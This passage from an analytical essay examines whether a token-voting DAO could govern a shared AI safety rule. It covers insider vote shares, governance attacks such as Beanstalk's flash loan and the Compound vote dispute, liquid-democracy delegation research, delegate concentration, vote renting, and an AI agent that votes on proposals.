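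If no one votes with this 60 percent and each remaining token counts as one vote, the team, its advisers and the private investors hold 25 million of the 40 million votes, or 62.5 percent. If these insiders vote with all their tokens but public buyers vote with only a fifth of theirs, insiders cast 25 million of 28 million votes, or 89 percent.

These figures also assume that insiders may vote with unvested tokens, which the project has set aside for them but not yet released. The white paper doesn't specify whether they may. If they can't, public buyers would start with all the votes. The private investors would receive their tokens over two years and the team over four, so insiders would have half the votes after two years and 62.5 percent after four, ignoring trades and newly created tokens. If only a fifth of the public tokens vote, insiders would have a majority of the votes cast after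 one year.

The ecosystem fund's 20 million tokens could also change the result. If they went to outside programmers who voted independently, the insiders' share would fall to 42 percent. If the team kept control of the tokens and voted with them, insiders would have 75 percent.

Giving each wallet votes equal to the square root of its tokens doesn't reliably limit the power of large holders. Suppose 25 insiders hold a million tokens each and 15,000 members of the public hold 1,000 each. The insiders own 62.5 percent of the tokens, but with one wallet per person they get only about 5 percent of the votes. If each insider splits the million tokens evenly across 1,000 wallets, every wallet is the same size, and the insiders get 62.5 percent of the votes. With even smaller wallets they would get more.

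### How 48 DAOs handle registration and supply

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied how large DAOs decide who may vote. They chose 48 with the largest treasuries in May 2024, provided each ran its governance on Ethereum, let anybody acquire voting tokens, and had held a vote in the previous six months. They read the governance programs and measured token holdings on 1 September 2025. The sample excludes small and dormant DAOs, which tend to be easier to attack, so the results probably make token voting look better than it usually is.

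In 36 of the 48 DAOs, token holders must register a wallet before they can vote. In 32 of those 36, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. The average was 21 percent, and holders don't vote with every registered token. The assumption that holders would vote with a fifth of Consensus Sentry's public tokens may therefore be generous.

Part of the explanation is that many people leave their tokens with an exchange or lend them out through smart contracts, some of which have no way to register. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and such contracts held more tokens than holders had registered. Pahari and colleagues conclude that registration disenfranchises legitimate voters. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the same DAO with and without registration, and people who leave their tokens on an exchange might not have voted anyway.

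The supply of votes can also change. Thirty of the 48 DAOs do not cap their total number of tokens. Eleven of these limit yearly growth, typically to 1 or 2 percent, but the other 19 can create any number. New tokens dilute everyone else's votes, so it matters who receives them. Consensus Sentry's supply would grow by 10 percent in the first year and eventually by 2 percent a year indefinitely. Of the new tokens, 70 percent would go to people who lock up tokens they already own.

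An ordinary company gives no vote to shares that it holds itself or that employees haven't yet earned. This rule is harder for DAOs to enforce because their voting programs treat all tokens alike. Pahari and colleagues found five DAOs in which people had registered unvested tokens to vote, and one that had registered tokens from its own treasury. They identified these tokens from wallet labels and similar clues, so they may have missed some. The Consensus Sentry calculation assumes that insiders can vote with unvested tokens, which a few large DAOs already allow.

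### Borrowed, bought and held for customers

Of the 28 real attacks and incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, 14 involved control of a large number of tokens, which an attacker doesn't always need to own.

Beanstalk, which ran a digital currency meant to keep a stable price, let a two-thirds majority carry out emergency proposals immediately. On 17 April 2022 an attacker took out a flash loan worth about $1 billion. A flash loan requires no security because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays within it. The loan gave the attacker a two-thirds majority long enough to pass a proposal that was presented as a donation to Ukraine but stole Beanstalk's assets. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. A shared AI standard also needs emergency powers, and the Beanstalk attack is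 a good reason not to give them to whoever holds the most tokens at that moment.

The winners of a disputed July 2024 vote at Compound, a lending service, allegedly bought their influence. A trader known as Humpy led a group called the Golden Boys, which wanted the DAO to put 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment scheme the group had designed. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Compound DAO passes $24 million proposal in alleged governance attack* records that two earlier attempts had failed. The third passed over a weekend by 682,191 votes to 633,636. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* reports allegations that the group had acquired large numbers of tokens on the open market.

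There are 10 million COMP tokens, so the proposal passed with the votes of fewer than 7 percent of them. The grant was about ten times the winning margin, and some people estimated that it would let Humpy influence later votes too. But Humpy soon cancelled the proposal in return for a product that would share 30 percent of Compound's reserves with people who lock up COMP. According to The Defiant's *Compound agrees to distribute 30% of reserves to COMP stakers*, Compound had been ready to use a wallet its team controlled to install a new voting program and shut out the delegate behind the proposal.

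COMP's price rose 6.2 percent in the day around the settlement, so investors apparently liked it. Because the deal was meant to make money for holders, the rise is decent evidence that it succeeded. If the Golden Boys had been bargaining over the chemistry cut-off instead, the same rise would not have been evidence of whether the new cut-off was safe.

An exchange can gain votes without buying or borrowing tokens, by using those it holds for customers. Pahari and colleagues report that in 2022 Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, registered to vote in the Uniswap DAO with its customers' tokens, then withdrew after a public outcry and claimed that the registration had been a mistake. Binance would have had the votes even though its customers had paid for the tokens and would have lost money if the price fell. Pahari and colleagues add that Binance is also the largest holder of tokens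 in Lido, a DAO which doesn't require voters to register, and could decide its votes alone.

Most of these cases concern finance, and several of the attackers only wanted to empty a treasury. That makes the danger fairly easy to measure, because buying votes becomes attractive when the treasury is worth more than the tokens needed to win a vote. An AI standards body could be worth taking over even if its treasury were empty, since a loose rule benefits developers outside it. If tokens cost $5 each, the investment fund that bought 210,000 of them to loosen the chemistry rule spent about $1 million, and it can resell them later. That would be cheap for a developer that earns an extra $10 million a year under the looser cut-off.

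### What the defences cost

A delay between a proposal and the count of tokens defeats flash loans, because the loan ends before the count. Some DAOs wait for only one block, about 12 seconds on Ethereum, which leaves no time to rally absent voters. A longer wait gives them a chance to vote, but it also slows honest proposals. If somebody finds a way past the chemistry filter on a Saturday night, a two-day delay leaves the flaw unfixed until Monday. Delays also do little to stop a patient buyer. Compound's delegates responded to the Golden Boys by proposing a contract to delay the execution of proposals. Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* points out that this contract wouldn't have stopped the Golden Boys.

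Lock-ups, which DAOs call staking, deal with buyers more directly. Holders must deposit their tokens in a contract before they can vote and can't sell them for a set period, so an attacker risks being stuck with tokens that the attack has made worthless. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study that combines a theoretical model with voting data, finds that concentrated ownership slows a platform's growth, but less so when tokens are hard to sell and holders have long-term incentives. This supports the general idea of lock-ups, but growth is a poor measure of safety, and a lock-up doesn't make holders bear the harm done to other people.

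Pahari and colleagues report that none of the DAOs in their study that use staking had suffered an attack by someone buying tokens. Fifteen of the 48 DAOs require staking before a holder can vote, and in those a median of only 27.4 percent of tokens was staked. On Curve, Angle and Frax, holders must lock their tokens for four years to get the most votes and the largest share of profits. Many prefer to hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them up, collects the profits and gives the holder a substitute token that is easy to sell. The intermediary keeps the votes, which the lock-up was meant to give to committed holders. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53 percent of the voting power in Curve, and another, Aura, controls 65 percent in Balancer.

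Identity checks would stop people from splitting their tokens over many wallets, so the square root would work as intended. Only two of the 48 DAOs use them. Goldfinch lets anyone own its tokens but requires an identity check before voting, and holders have registered just 0.43 percent of the supply. Nexus Mutual requires the check before anyone can own a token, and its holders have registered 72 percent. The timing of the check may therefore matter more than people's dislike of it, although two DAOs are far too few to be sure. Checks also let a central organisation decide who counts as a voter, and they can exclude whole countries.

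A standards body that knows who its voters are could give each person one vote. It would then not need tokens to prevent fake identities, which was one of the better reasons for using them.

Feichtinger and colleagues also suggest limiting what a vote can change, so that an attacker has less to gain. For a shared AI standard, token holders could decide on fees, budgets and the creation of new tokens, where they bear much of the loss from their own mistakes. They shouldn't set the chemistry cut-off, because the people it endangers hold no tokens. But somebody else must then set the cut-off, and investors may pay less for a token that gives them no say over the rules.

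## When does delegating votes lead to better decisions?

Few token holders will ever test a chemistry filter, and most don't vote. Delegation lets them hand the decision to someone who knows more. Hall's *Liquid Democracy* lists AI oversight among the uses of delegation, but it also lists low participation and the concentration of votes as problems. Whether delegation improves decisions depends on how many people delegate, how they choose their delegates, and whether voters tend to make the same mistakes.

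### How a vote travels

In the simplest case, an investor with 1,000 tokens assigns them all to Ana, the nurse at the poison-control centre, and she casts them with her own. The investor could also split them, giving 600 to Ana and 400 to a toxicologist. If the two disagree, Ana's side gains a net 200 votes from the investor. Delegation can also form a chain. If Ana passes her votes to the toxicologist, the investor's tokens go too, and he votes on behalf of people who may never have heard of him. The investor could also choose delegates by topic, such as Ana for health rules and a lawyer for privacy rules.

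The Internet Computer, a blockchain whose token holders vote on changes to its software, uses a variant called following. Internet Computer's *Neurons* explains the rules. Holders lock their tokens in accounts called neurons, and each neuron can follow up to 15 others on each topic. It casts its whole vote with the majority of those it follows. A neuron that follows ten others votes yes once six of them have voted yes, and no once five have voted no. A tie therefore counts as a no, so following an even number of neurons slightly favours leaving things as they are.

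A holder can also name a catch-all neuron to follow on topics where they have made no other choice, except on governance proposals. The catch-all doesn't replace a chosen delegate who doesn't vote. If the investor follows the lawyer on privacy and the lawyer doesn't vote, the investor's vote is lost, even if the catch-all neuron voted.

The Internet Computer also takes voting power away from inactive followers. A holder must vote, choose whom to follow or confirm existing choices at least once every six months. Otherwise the neuron's voting power falls to zero over the next month, and the system deletes its list of neurons to follow. *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation*, a post on the project's forum, adds that voting power returns as soon as the holder does any of these things. A rule like this would at least remind Ana's investors that she has their votes, but it wouldn't make them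 read her record. The Internet Computer pays rewards for votes cast through following, so holders have a reason to confirm their choices without checking them.

Delegation by topic also requires someone to sort the proposals. Internet Computer's *Proposal Topics and Types* assigns every type of proposal to a topic in advance. The chemistry cut-off could go under chemical weapons or under access to medical information, and that choice would determine which delegates decide it.

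Chains can also form cycles. If Ana delegates to the toxicologist, he delegates to a farmer and the farmer delegates to Ana, nobody is left to vote. LiquidFeedback, which the German Pirate Party adopted in 2010, ignores delegations that form a cycle, according to *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021). Under the Internet Computer's rules, one direct vote should break the cycle, because each neuron copies the vote of the neuron it follows as soon as that vote is cast.

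### Five voters, eleven voters and one expert

Suppose voters must choose between two cut-offs, and all of them want the one that causes fewer deaths and injuries. Each voter picks the right one 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In a group of five, exactly three are right 34.6 percent of the time, exactly four 25.9 percent and all five 7.8 percent, so the majority is right 68.3 percent of the time. With 11 voters this rises to 75.3 percent, and with thousands it approaches 100 percent. This result is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785.

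Suppose an outside expert is right 70 percent of the time. If everyone delegates to her, the group of five does slightly better than it would by voting, and the group of 11 does worse. She is right more often than any one of the 11, but when they all delegate to her, their votes no longer offset one another's mistakes.

The result for the group of five changes if the expert is already a member. With four ordinary voters and the expert all voting, the majority is right 71.7 percent of the time. If one ordinary voter delegates to her, accuracy rises only slightly, to 72.0 percent, which is the highest that delegation achieves here. If a second also delegates, she holds three of the five votes and decides alone, so accuracy drops to 70 percent.

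These sums depend on ordinary voters being independent and better than a coin toss. The table shows what happens otherwise.

| Ordinary voters | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time, independent mistakes | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| Each right 60% of the time, identical mistakes | 60% | 60% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent mistakes | 31.7% | 24.7% |

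People can easily be right less than half the time when a wrong answer looks attractive. Many voters might assume that a stricter filter is safer because they don't think of the patients whose treatment it delays. A larger electorate then makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and delegating to the expert who is right 70 percent of the time would be much better.

### When everyone reads the same report

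Voters who get their information from the same place can make the same mistakes. Suppose the 11 voters sometimes all copy one newspaper, which is right 60 percent of the time, and otherwise think independently. If they copy it more than about 35 percent of the time, the expert is more accurate than their vote, provided her accuracy stays at 70 percent. For a very large electorate, that threshold is 75 percent.

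But a delegate can be misled too. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies voters who choose their delegates before public news arrives, such as an audit or a misleading report. In one example, ordinary voters are right 60 percent of the time whatever the news. One star voter is always right after one kind of news but right only 40 percent of the time after the other. Both kinds are equally likely, so the star is right 70 percent of the time overall. If everyone delegates to the star, so is the group, whereas a large group voting directly would almost always be right.

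It can even help to delegate to someone with a worse average. In another example, half the voters are steady and are right 60 percent of the time, whatever the news. The other half are volatile. They are always right after good news but only 30 percent of the time after bad news, an average of 65 percent. If everyone casts their own vote, only about 45 percent of the votes are correct after bad news, so a large group gets the answer wrong. Overall, the group is right about half the time. If each volatile voter delegates to a different steady one, the group is almost always right.

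Gilbert and colleagues' most cautious remedy is to delegate only to people who are better than you by a clear margin in both situations. This is reasonable but requires a lot of information. They assume that voters already have reliable labels for who is better and don't say how to produce them. Producing them for the chemistry rule would be very difficult because gas attacks are so rare.

### Can a delegation rule be safe?

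Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, in *Liquid Democracy*, asked whether any delegation rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as direct voting. They define a rule's gain as the probability that the group is right under that rule minus the probability that it is right when everyone votes directly. They then set two requirements:

- Positive gain: there is a fixed amount γ > 0 such that, for every sufficiently large number of voters, the gain is at least γ in at least one possible network.
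- Do no harm: for any ε > 0, however small, the loss is no more than ε in every network with enough voters.

Both requirements are fairly weak, and Kahng and colleagues make the generous assumption that people delegate only to someone more accurate than themselves. They still prove that no local rule can satisfy both requirements. Under a local rule, each voter knows which of her contacts are more accurate than she is by at least a set margin, but she knows nothing about the rest of the network, so she can't tell how many other people are about to choose the same delegate.

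Their example is a star-shaped network. The person in the middle is right 80 percent of the time, and everyone else is right two-thirds of the time and knows only her. If they all delegate to her, each of their votes is more likely to be right, but the group is right only 80 percent of the time. A large group voting directly would almost always be right.

A central algorithm can avoid this by capping the votes any delegate receives. Kahng and colleagues show that such a rule meets both requirements under mild assumptions about voters' accuracy. In a token system, though, the cap would need identity checks, as square-root voting does.

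Halpern and colleagues are more optimistic. They remove the network and let anyone delegate to anyone. Delegation then does well if it meets two conditions: the largest delegate's share of the votes must shrink towards zero as the electorate grows, and delegation must raise the average accuracy behind each vote by at least a fixed amount. They prove that three patterns of behaviour satisfy both:

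- Everyone has the same chance of delegating, and those who do pick at random among people more accurate than themselves.
- Less accurate voters delegate more often, but they pick anyone at random.
- Everyone has the same chance of delegating, and more accurate people are more likely to be picked.

The two papers' results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how people find delegates. Random choice spreads votes widely, but real voters tend to pick names they have heard of. The Internet Computer publishes a list of "known neurons" to help token holders choose. In the Pirate Party, a linguistics professor collected so many delegations that Der Spiegel compared his vote to a decree. Delegation in an AI standards body with a few famous safety researchers as delegates would probably resemble the star network more than Halpern and colleagues' models.

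### People delegate too much

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, tested how people use the option to delegate their votes. In their theory, when a group has known experts and some voters who are barely better than a coin toss, some level of delegation always beats having everyone vote, though the best level is low.

In the first experiment, 300 people, mostly students, voted in groups on which of two boxes held a prize. Each received a hint and learned how likely it was to be right. Experts' hints were right 70 percent of the time, while the accuracy of everyone else's hints varied between 50 and 70 percent. Groups of five had one expert, and groups of 15 had three. In some rounds the non-experts could delegate to an expert, and in others they could abstain.

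In a group of five, the theory predicts that the majority is right 71.7 percent of the time if everyone votes. This rises to 73.1 percent if non-experts delegate only when their hint is less than 54.3 percent reliable, which happens about one time in five. In a group of 15, the best use of delegation raises accuracy from 83.2 to 84.3 percent.

Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have, but abstained about as often as the theory recommends. Even non-experts whose hints were at least 65 percent reliable delegated 37 percent of the time in groups of five, but abstained only 9 percent.

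Delegation tended to produce slightly fewer correct decisions than voting by everyone, but the differences were not statistically significant. Mooers and colleagues therefore used the data to simulate the experiment 100,000 times and compared the two methods on the decisions where they disagreed. Voting by everyone was right more often in 70 percent of the simulations for groups of five and 67 percent for groups of 15. For groups of five, the methods disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and the most likely result was that delegation was right in 46 percent of those cases and voting in 54 percent. At those rates, delegation makes only about two more mistakes per hundred decisions than voting by everyone.

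The second experiment removed the explicit percentages. Online, 550 people watched 300 moving dots for one second and judged whether some were drifting left or right. The experts were those in the top fifth on recent rounds. Participants again delegated much more often than they abstained. Voting by everyone did better than delegation in 87 percent of simulations for groups of five, 97 percent for groups of 15 and 95 percent for a group of 125. Participants judged their own accuracy well but overestimated the experts' accuracy. On the easier version of the task, they thought experts were right 71 percent of the time, but the true figure was 63 percent.

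Mooers and colleagues suspect that people compare themselves with the expert and forget about everybody else. This is plausible, and a token holder who knows nothing about toxicology would be just as tempted to make that comparison. In a smaller, more encouraging experiment by Halpern's team, which Mooers and colleagues describe, groups of people who knew each other answered general-knowledge questions. Votes tended to move to more competent members, but delegation didn't significantly increase the share of correct answers.

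These experiments leave out two reasons to delegate. Voting took participants almost no effort, but studying a chemistry filter might take days, and thousands of token holders won't all do it. Also, nobody in the experiments was trying to take over the group. The investment fund that bought 210,000 tokens could win the chemistry vote only because most holders didn't vote. If absent holders had assigned 300,000 tokens to an attentive delegate, she could have outvoted the fund. Abstention did well in the laboratory, but in a token vote it makes it easier to win by buying tokens.

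### What if there is no correct answer?

All these accuracy figures rest on the assumption that voters want the same thing. Kahng and colleagues give the example of a country choosing between two economic policies, where one is objectively better only after people have picked a measure, such as GDP in ten years. A charter can supply a measure for the chemistry rule, but voters may still disagree about how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one dangerous answer.

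Suppose 11 well-informed voters divide six to five in favour of the strict cut-off, and Ana is one of the five who prefer the looser one. If one of the six delegates to her because she knows more about poisons, the looser cut-off wins six to five, even though most voters prefer the strict one and nobody has made a factual mistake.

Delegation can still help people express their values if they choose someone who shares them. Kahng and colleagues cite a model by Green-Armytage in which voters hold positions along a line but express them imprecisely. In that model, delegation can only reduce the gap between a voter's position and the vote cast for her. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2018), however, models voters who each want their vote to match their own preference, which they know imperfectly. Once nobody wants to change their choice, the average accuracy of those votes can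 be anywhere from 50 percentage points worse to 50 points better than under direct voting. In a three-voter example with conflicting preferences, Mooers and colleagues found that delegation had no advantage over abstention.

We can also judge delegation by whether it brings the result closer to what the whole electorate would have chosen. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) uses this standard for a vote on local projects in the Swiss town of Aarau. If half the voters abstain, a free clothes exchange and a boule project, which got 64 percent of their points from those voters, lose their funding. The standard works without a correct answer, but it covers only people who had a vote, so it would leave out the train passengers.

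Delegates could make their values on the chemistry rule easier to compare. The strict cut-off causes 760 needless refusals for each extra dangerous answer it stops. Ana could publish the largest number of needless refusals she would accept for each extra dangerous answer stopped. Holders could then choose a delegate whose number is close to their own, and anyone could check whether Ana voted in line with hers.

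## Whom do delegates answer to in practice?

Ana can publish the number of needless refusals she would accept, but somebody still has to check that she votes accordingly. In principle she answers to her investors, who can take their votes back at any time. But records from large DAOs suggest that a few delegates hold most of the delegated votes, and that the people who chose them rarely reconsider.

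### Thirteen delegates at Compound, one at ENS

*Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) traced delegations in five DAOs from their launch to 19 June 2025. At Compound, a lending service, 13 delegates held more than half of the delegated votes. At Uniswap, a token exchange that runs on smart contracts, 16 did. At the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain accounts readable names, one delegate held half.

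The Gini coefficient for voting power, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one holder has everything), was above 0.94 in all five DAOs. The number of delegates needed for a majority is more informative, because the coefficient can be misleading when thousands of accounts have almost no votes, as they do here. If 100 of 10,000 delegates shared all the votes equally, the coefficient would be 0.99, but 51 of them would have to agree to win. Compound's coefficient is also 0.99, but 13 delegates are enough.

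Holders at Uniswap and Compound must name a delegate before they can vote, and most who register name themselves. Self-delegations make up 92 percent of delegations at Uniswap and 83 percent at Compound. At ENS the share is only 29 percent, and more than 6,600 accounts there chose the same delegate.

Messias and Ide conclude that delegation amplifies the inequality of token ownership, but their figures are mixed. At Compound, 19 accounts own half of the tokens and 13 delegates hold half of the delegated votes, which fits the claim. At Uniswap, however, no more than eight accounts own half of the tokens, while 16 delegates hold half of the delegated votes. Both comparisons are imperfect because some of the largest accounts are treasuries that don't vote.

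In 39 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest token holders already had more than half of the voting power. In about a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates' combined share was more than 5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. At Gitcoin, which funds software projects, it was 19.5 points higher. The difference was negligible in about 40 percent of the DAOs with delegation. So delegation sometimes increases the concentration of voting power, but most of it comes from token holdings.

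In most DAOs, all of a wallet's votes must go to one delegate. The 0x Protocol, a system for trading tokens, lets holders split a wallet's votes among several delegates, and it was the only DAO in the study where delegated votes were less concentrated than direct ones. Splitting may explain the difference, but a single case can't prove it, and holders had registered only about 5 percent of 0x's tokens. Pahari and colleagues propose that exchanges use the same feature to pass the votes on customers' tokens back to those customers.

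### How people find a delegate

Many holders choose a delegate on the voting website Tally, which can list delegates by votes, by number of backers or in random order. Messias and Ide argue that sorting by votes helps the biggest delegates grow. This is plausible, given how strongly rankings influence shoppers, but Messias and Ide didn't test whether holders choose differently when the order changes.

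Their remedy is to match token holders with delegates who share their interests, much as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat website compares a voter's opinions with the parties' positions. As a first step, they collected posts from the forums of 14 DAOs and linked 391 accounts to people who had written there. They used a language model to extract keywords from the posts and software to sort the writers into five groups, such as people who care most about finance or about governance rules.

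According to the paper's abstract, delegations often don't match what holders want. Sorting writers into groups doesn't establish this, because it doesn't compare holders with the delegates they chose. The method also has no data on people who never post, who probably need the most help choosing a delegate. For the chemistry rule, a website could ask each holder for their own limit on needless refusals and list first the delegates whose published numbers are closest to it.

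### The investor and the student clubs

Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* that choosing a delegate with no obvious ties to powerful investors can backfire for token holders who dislike those investors. They studied Uniswap from September 2020 to April 2022. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture capital firm, was an early investor in Uniswap, putting in $11 million and receiving a large allocation of tokens.

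The study covers 48 votes, including early polls and binding decisions, and the 84 accounts that were among the five largest voters in at least one vote. On average, the largest voter cast 46 percent of the votes and the two largest cast 65 percent. Bongaerts and colleagues identified delegates with ties to a16z by matching the names on a16z's web page about its delegate programme to accounts. The list includes student blockchain clubs at Stanford, Berkeley and other universities, and companies such as Gauntlet, which advises DAOs on financial risk.

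a16z's own account controlled up to 15 million votes, but a binding proposal needed 40 million, so a16z couldn't pass one alone. It voted on eleven binding proposals, and only once did an affiliated delegate vote the other way. Affiliates also put forward 36 percent of the binding proposals. Bongaerts and colleagues suspect window-dressing. On their account, holders who value decentralisation avoid a16z and choose a student club instead. The club then votes as a16z does, and a16z gets support that these holders would never have given it directly.

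The study's main statistical evidence is that an a16z affiliate received roughly 2,700 to 3,500 times as many votes from others as a comparable delegate with no tie to a16z. The multiple is so large partly because the typical account had no delegated votes on a typical day. More importantly, the study doesn't separate votes that a16z assigned to its affiliates from votes that other holders gave them. If most came from a16z, the result shows that a16z gave votes to delegates in its own programme, and there is little evidence that anyone else was misled.

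The voting record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because large voters without ties to a16z voted with the firm about as often. Agreement is normal in DAOs. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) assembled a sample of 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs for *DAO-AI*, and the winning side's median share of the vote was 99 percent. A delegate who supported every popular proposal would appear loyal to almost any investor.

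Votes alone don't establish intent. The students may have followed instructions, deferred to a firm with more staff, or reached the same view independently. a16z may also have picked people who already agreed with it. A contract giving a16z a say over their votes, or a pattern of a16z taking votes away from delegates who opposed it, would be much better evidence. Without such evidence, the study shows an opportunity for capture but doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test.

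An investor can gain influence even when a delegate is sincere. Suppose a fund that owns shares in an AI developer assigns 150,000 votes to Ana, who already prefers the looser cut-off. She doesn't have to change her mind or speak to the fund. Other holders, who would never trust the fund, may then assign her their votes too because she is a nurse and is near the top of the list.

### Why trust can make a delegate dangerous

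Ana's backers may stop checking on her because she has served them well. Fabi, Laturnus and Rossello (2026) model this idea mathematically in *Delegated Control, Agency Conflicts and Endogenous Governance Cycles in Token-Based Platforms*. Their model has a leading delegate and a challenger. Each is either honest or willing to steal the DAO's treasury, and token holders can't tell which.

A new delegate works hard, and the DAO prospers. Holders see the results but not the effort or the motive. After every vote that passes without a theft, they lower their estimate of the odds that the delegate is dishonest:

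new odds = old odds × (1 − q)

Here q is the probability that a dishonest delegate would have stolen the money on that occasion. Suppose holders initially think there is a 20 percent chance that the delegate is dishonest, and q is one half. That chance falls to 11 percent after one clean vote, 6 percent after two and 3 percent after three. But if a dishonest delegate would never steal while people were watching, q is zero and the clean record is no evidence of honesty.

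Checking on a delegate takes time, so a holder does it only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

P × (1 − θ) × G > c

P is the chance that her vote decides who leads, θ is the chance that she would pick the better delegate without checking, G is what she gains if the better one wins, and c is the cost of checking. If P is one in 1,000, θ is 60 percent and G is $5,000, checking is worth $2 to her. As she comes to trust the delegate, she expects to lose less by keeping him, so G falls. If it falls to $500, checking is worth 20 cents. Checking is also worth less in a larger electorate, because each vote is less likely to be decisive.

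Once enough holders stop checking, a dishonest delegate takes the treasury if it is worth more than he could earn by staying in office. The token's price collapses, a new delegate takes over, holders become suspicious again, and the cycle restarts. If accounts are anonymous, the thief can return under another name.

In the model, a dishonest delegate works harder than an honest one at first, because a more successful DAO has more money to steal. Holders therefore can't identify honest delegates by their performance. They are better protected if delegates have permanent identities, because they can then delay part of a delegate's pay for years and permanently exclude anyone who steals.

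This is an early draft, and nobody has observed the full cycle. Fabi and colleagues looked for real cases in 31 organisations and found 15 attempts to take treasury funds, ten of them successful. All 15 came from outsiders rather than trusted delegates. The successful attacks happened mainly where few people were paying attention, which supports the part of the model about monitoring. The rest comes from simulations that assume some delegates are waiting for a chance to steal.

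Betrayal would be much harder to notice in an AI standards body. In the model, the delegate loses her reputation because everyone can see that the treasury is empty. A delegate who voted for a looser chemistry filter in return for a consulting job could give respectable reasons for the vote. Unless the job came to light, she would keep her reputation and her votes, and the correction that restarts the model's cycle would not happen.

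### Renting votes

The investment fund bought 210,000 tokens for about $1 million and can resell them, so its real cost depends mainly on how the token price changes. If the looser cut-off causes a scandal and the price falls by 10 percent, the fund loses $105,000.

Renting votes would avoid this risk. Suppose the fund offers holders 5 cents per token to delegate to an account of its choice for one vote. An investor with 1,000 tokens would get $50 and keep her tokens. She expects the looser cut-off to cost her $500, but if her votes have only a one-in-1,000 chance of deciding the result, selling them costs her 50 cents on average, so she accepts. If 210 such investors do the same, the fund gets 210,000 votes for $10,500. When the price falls, each investor loses $450 after counting the $50 payment.

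Holders already give up votes for income when they lock up tokens through intermediaries such as Convex. Besides its majority in Curve, Convex has 46 percent of the votes in Frax, and another intermediary, StakeDAO, has 57 percent in Angle, according to Pahari and colleagues. Many of these holders value their vote less than the income and a token they can sell at any time, though they aren't selling their vote on a particular proposal.

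A ban on renting votes would be hard to enforce if the money changed hands privately. Delegations are public, though, so a move of 210,000 votes to an unknown account shortly before a decision would at least be visible. A standards body could count only delegations that were in place before the proposal was published. The fund would then have to rent votes without knowing what it would need them for, or pay for them all the time.

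### Pay, disclosure and recall

Studying a chemistry filter takes days, so unpaid delegates are likely to be people with spare time or an employer who benefits. Some DAOs therefore pay delegates. According to Fabi and colleagues, Uniswap offers up to $6,000 a month to delegates who meet its participation criteria, and in 2025 Polygon paid 14 active delegates between $624 and $10,519 a quarter. These payments mostly reward participation. They are also too small to compete with a serious bribe, since $6,000 a month is $72,000 a year and the developer in the chemistry example stands to gain $10 million a year.

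Fabi and colleagues would pay delegates mainly in locked tokens that they forfeit after misconduct. In their simulations, paying more in tokens reduces thefts, but only up to a point, because creating tokens to pay delegates lowers the price of all tokens. For an AI standard, paying in tokens would also give Ana the investors' motive to please developers. A cash deposit would be better, provided she could lose it only for concealing a payment. If she could also lose it for an unpopular vote, she would vote with the majority.

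Disclosure could help holders judge a delegate before they choose her. a16z published its list of delegates, but a holder had to know that the list existed and match its names to accounts. A standards body could require each delegate's page to show her employer, her clients and the largest sources of her votes. Fabi and colleagues also want independent audits, and scores based on the quality of a delegate's past decisions instead of how many votes she casts or proposals she makes, since she can inflate those counts. But disclosing vote sources requires identity checks, because a fund could otherwise pose as 100 small supporters.

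Token holders in most DAOs with delegation can already recall their delegates, but they don't seem to do it often. Bongaerts and colleagues found no significant change in delegations while votes were under way, and they compare a delegate's position to a long-term seat on a company's board. Changing delegates also required a transaction fee, which averaged about $18 during the period they studied, so someone with $100 of tokens would be unlikely to pay it over one bad vote.

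Accounts differ on whether a delegate loses her votes when her backers sell their tokens. Bongaerts and colleagues report that a Uniswap delegate keeps the votes until the buyer assigns them to somebody else. Fabi and colleagues report that the delegate's votes fall as soon as the holder's balance does. If the first account is right, a delegate could cast votes for people who no longer have any stake in the organisation. A standards body should make sure that its own program ends a delegation when the tokens are sold.

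Delegations could also expire unless holders renew them, as the Internet Computer's do. This removes votes from forgotten delegates, but it can also help an attacker. If holders of two-thirds of Ana's 300,000 votes forget to renew, she is left with 100,000, and the fund can defeat her with its 210,000 tokens.

Two of the DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' study, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, elect representatives instead. Voters choose a council of seven for six months. Each member has one vote regardless of how much support he or she received, so no one can accumulate votes, and regular elections remind holders to review members' records. But voters give up the right to recall a member mid-term, and an investor needs to win over only four people for a majority. Neither DAO vets its candidates. Because the elections take place outside the blockchain, the new council also depends on the old one to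 hand over control of the shared account. Arbitrum and Synthetix avoid that problem by holding elections on-chain and having a program transfer control.

For a chemistry rule, accountable decision-makers matter more than a particular form of organisation. Pahari and colleagues' objection that elected councils abandon the core idea of a DAO therefore matters little here.

### Software that votes for its owner

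An AI agent could replace Ana by reading every proposal and voting as its owner wishes. Arbitrum members have discussed personal voting agents like this. Capponi and colleagues tested a related idea by building an agent and comparing its choices with the results of past votes.

The agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each proposal it gathered the text, the forum discussion, the pattern of votes so far, similar past proposals and market data. It then chose the option it expected to maximise the organisation's long-term growth. Its choice matched the final result 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the average human voter. A version without access to the discussion or the votes still matched the result 91.7 percent of the time, so the agent wasn't merely copying the running count.

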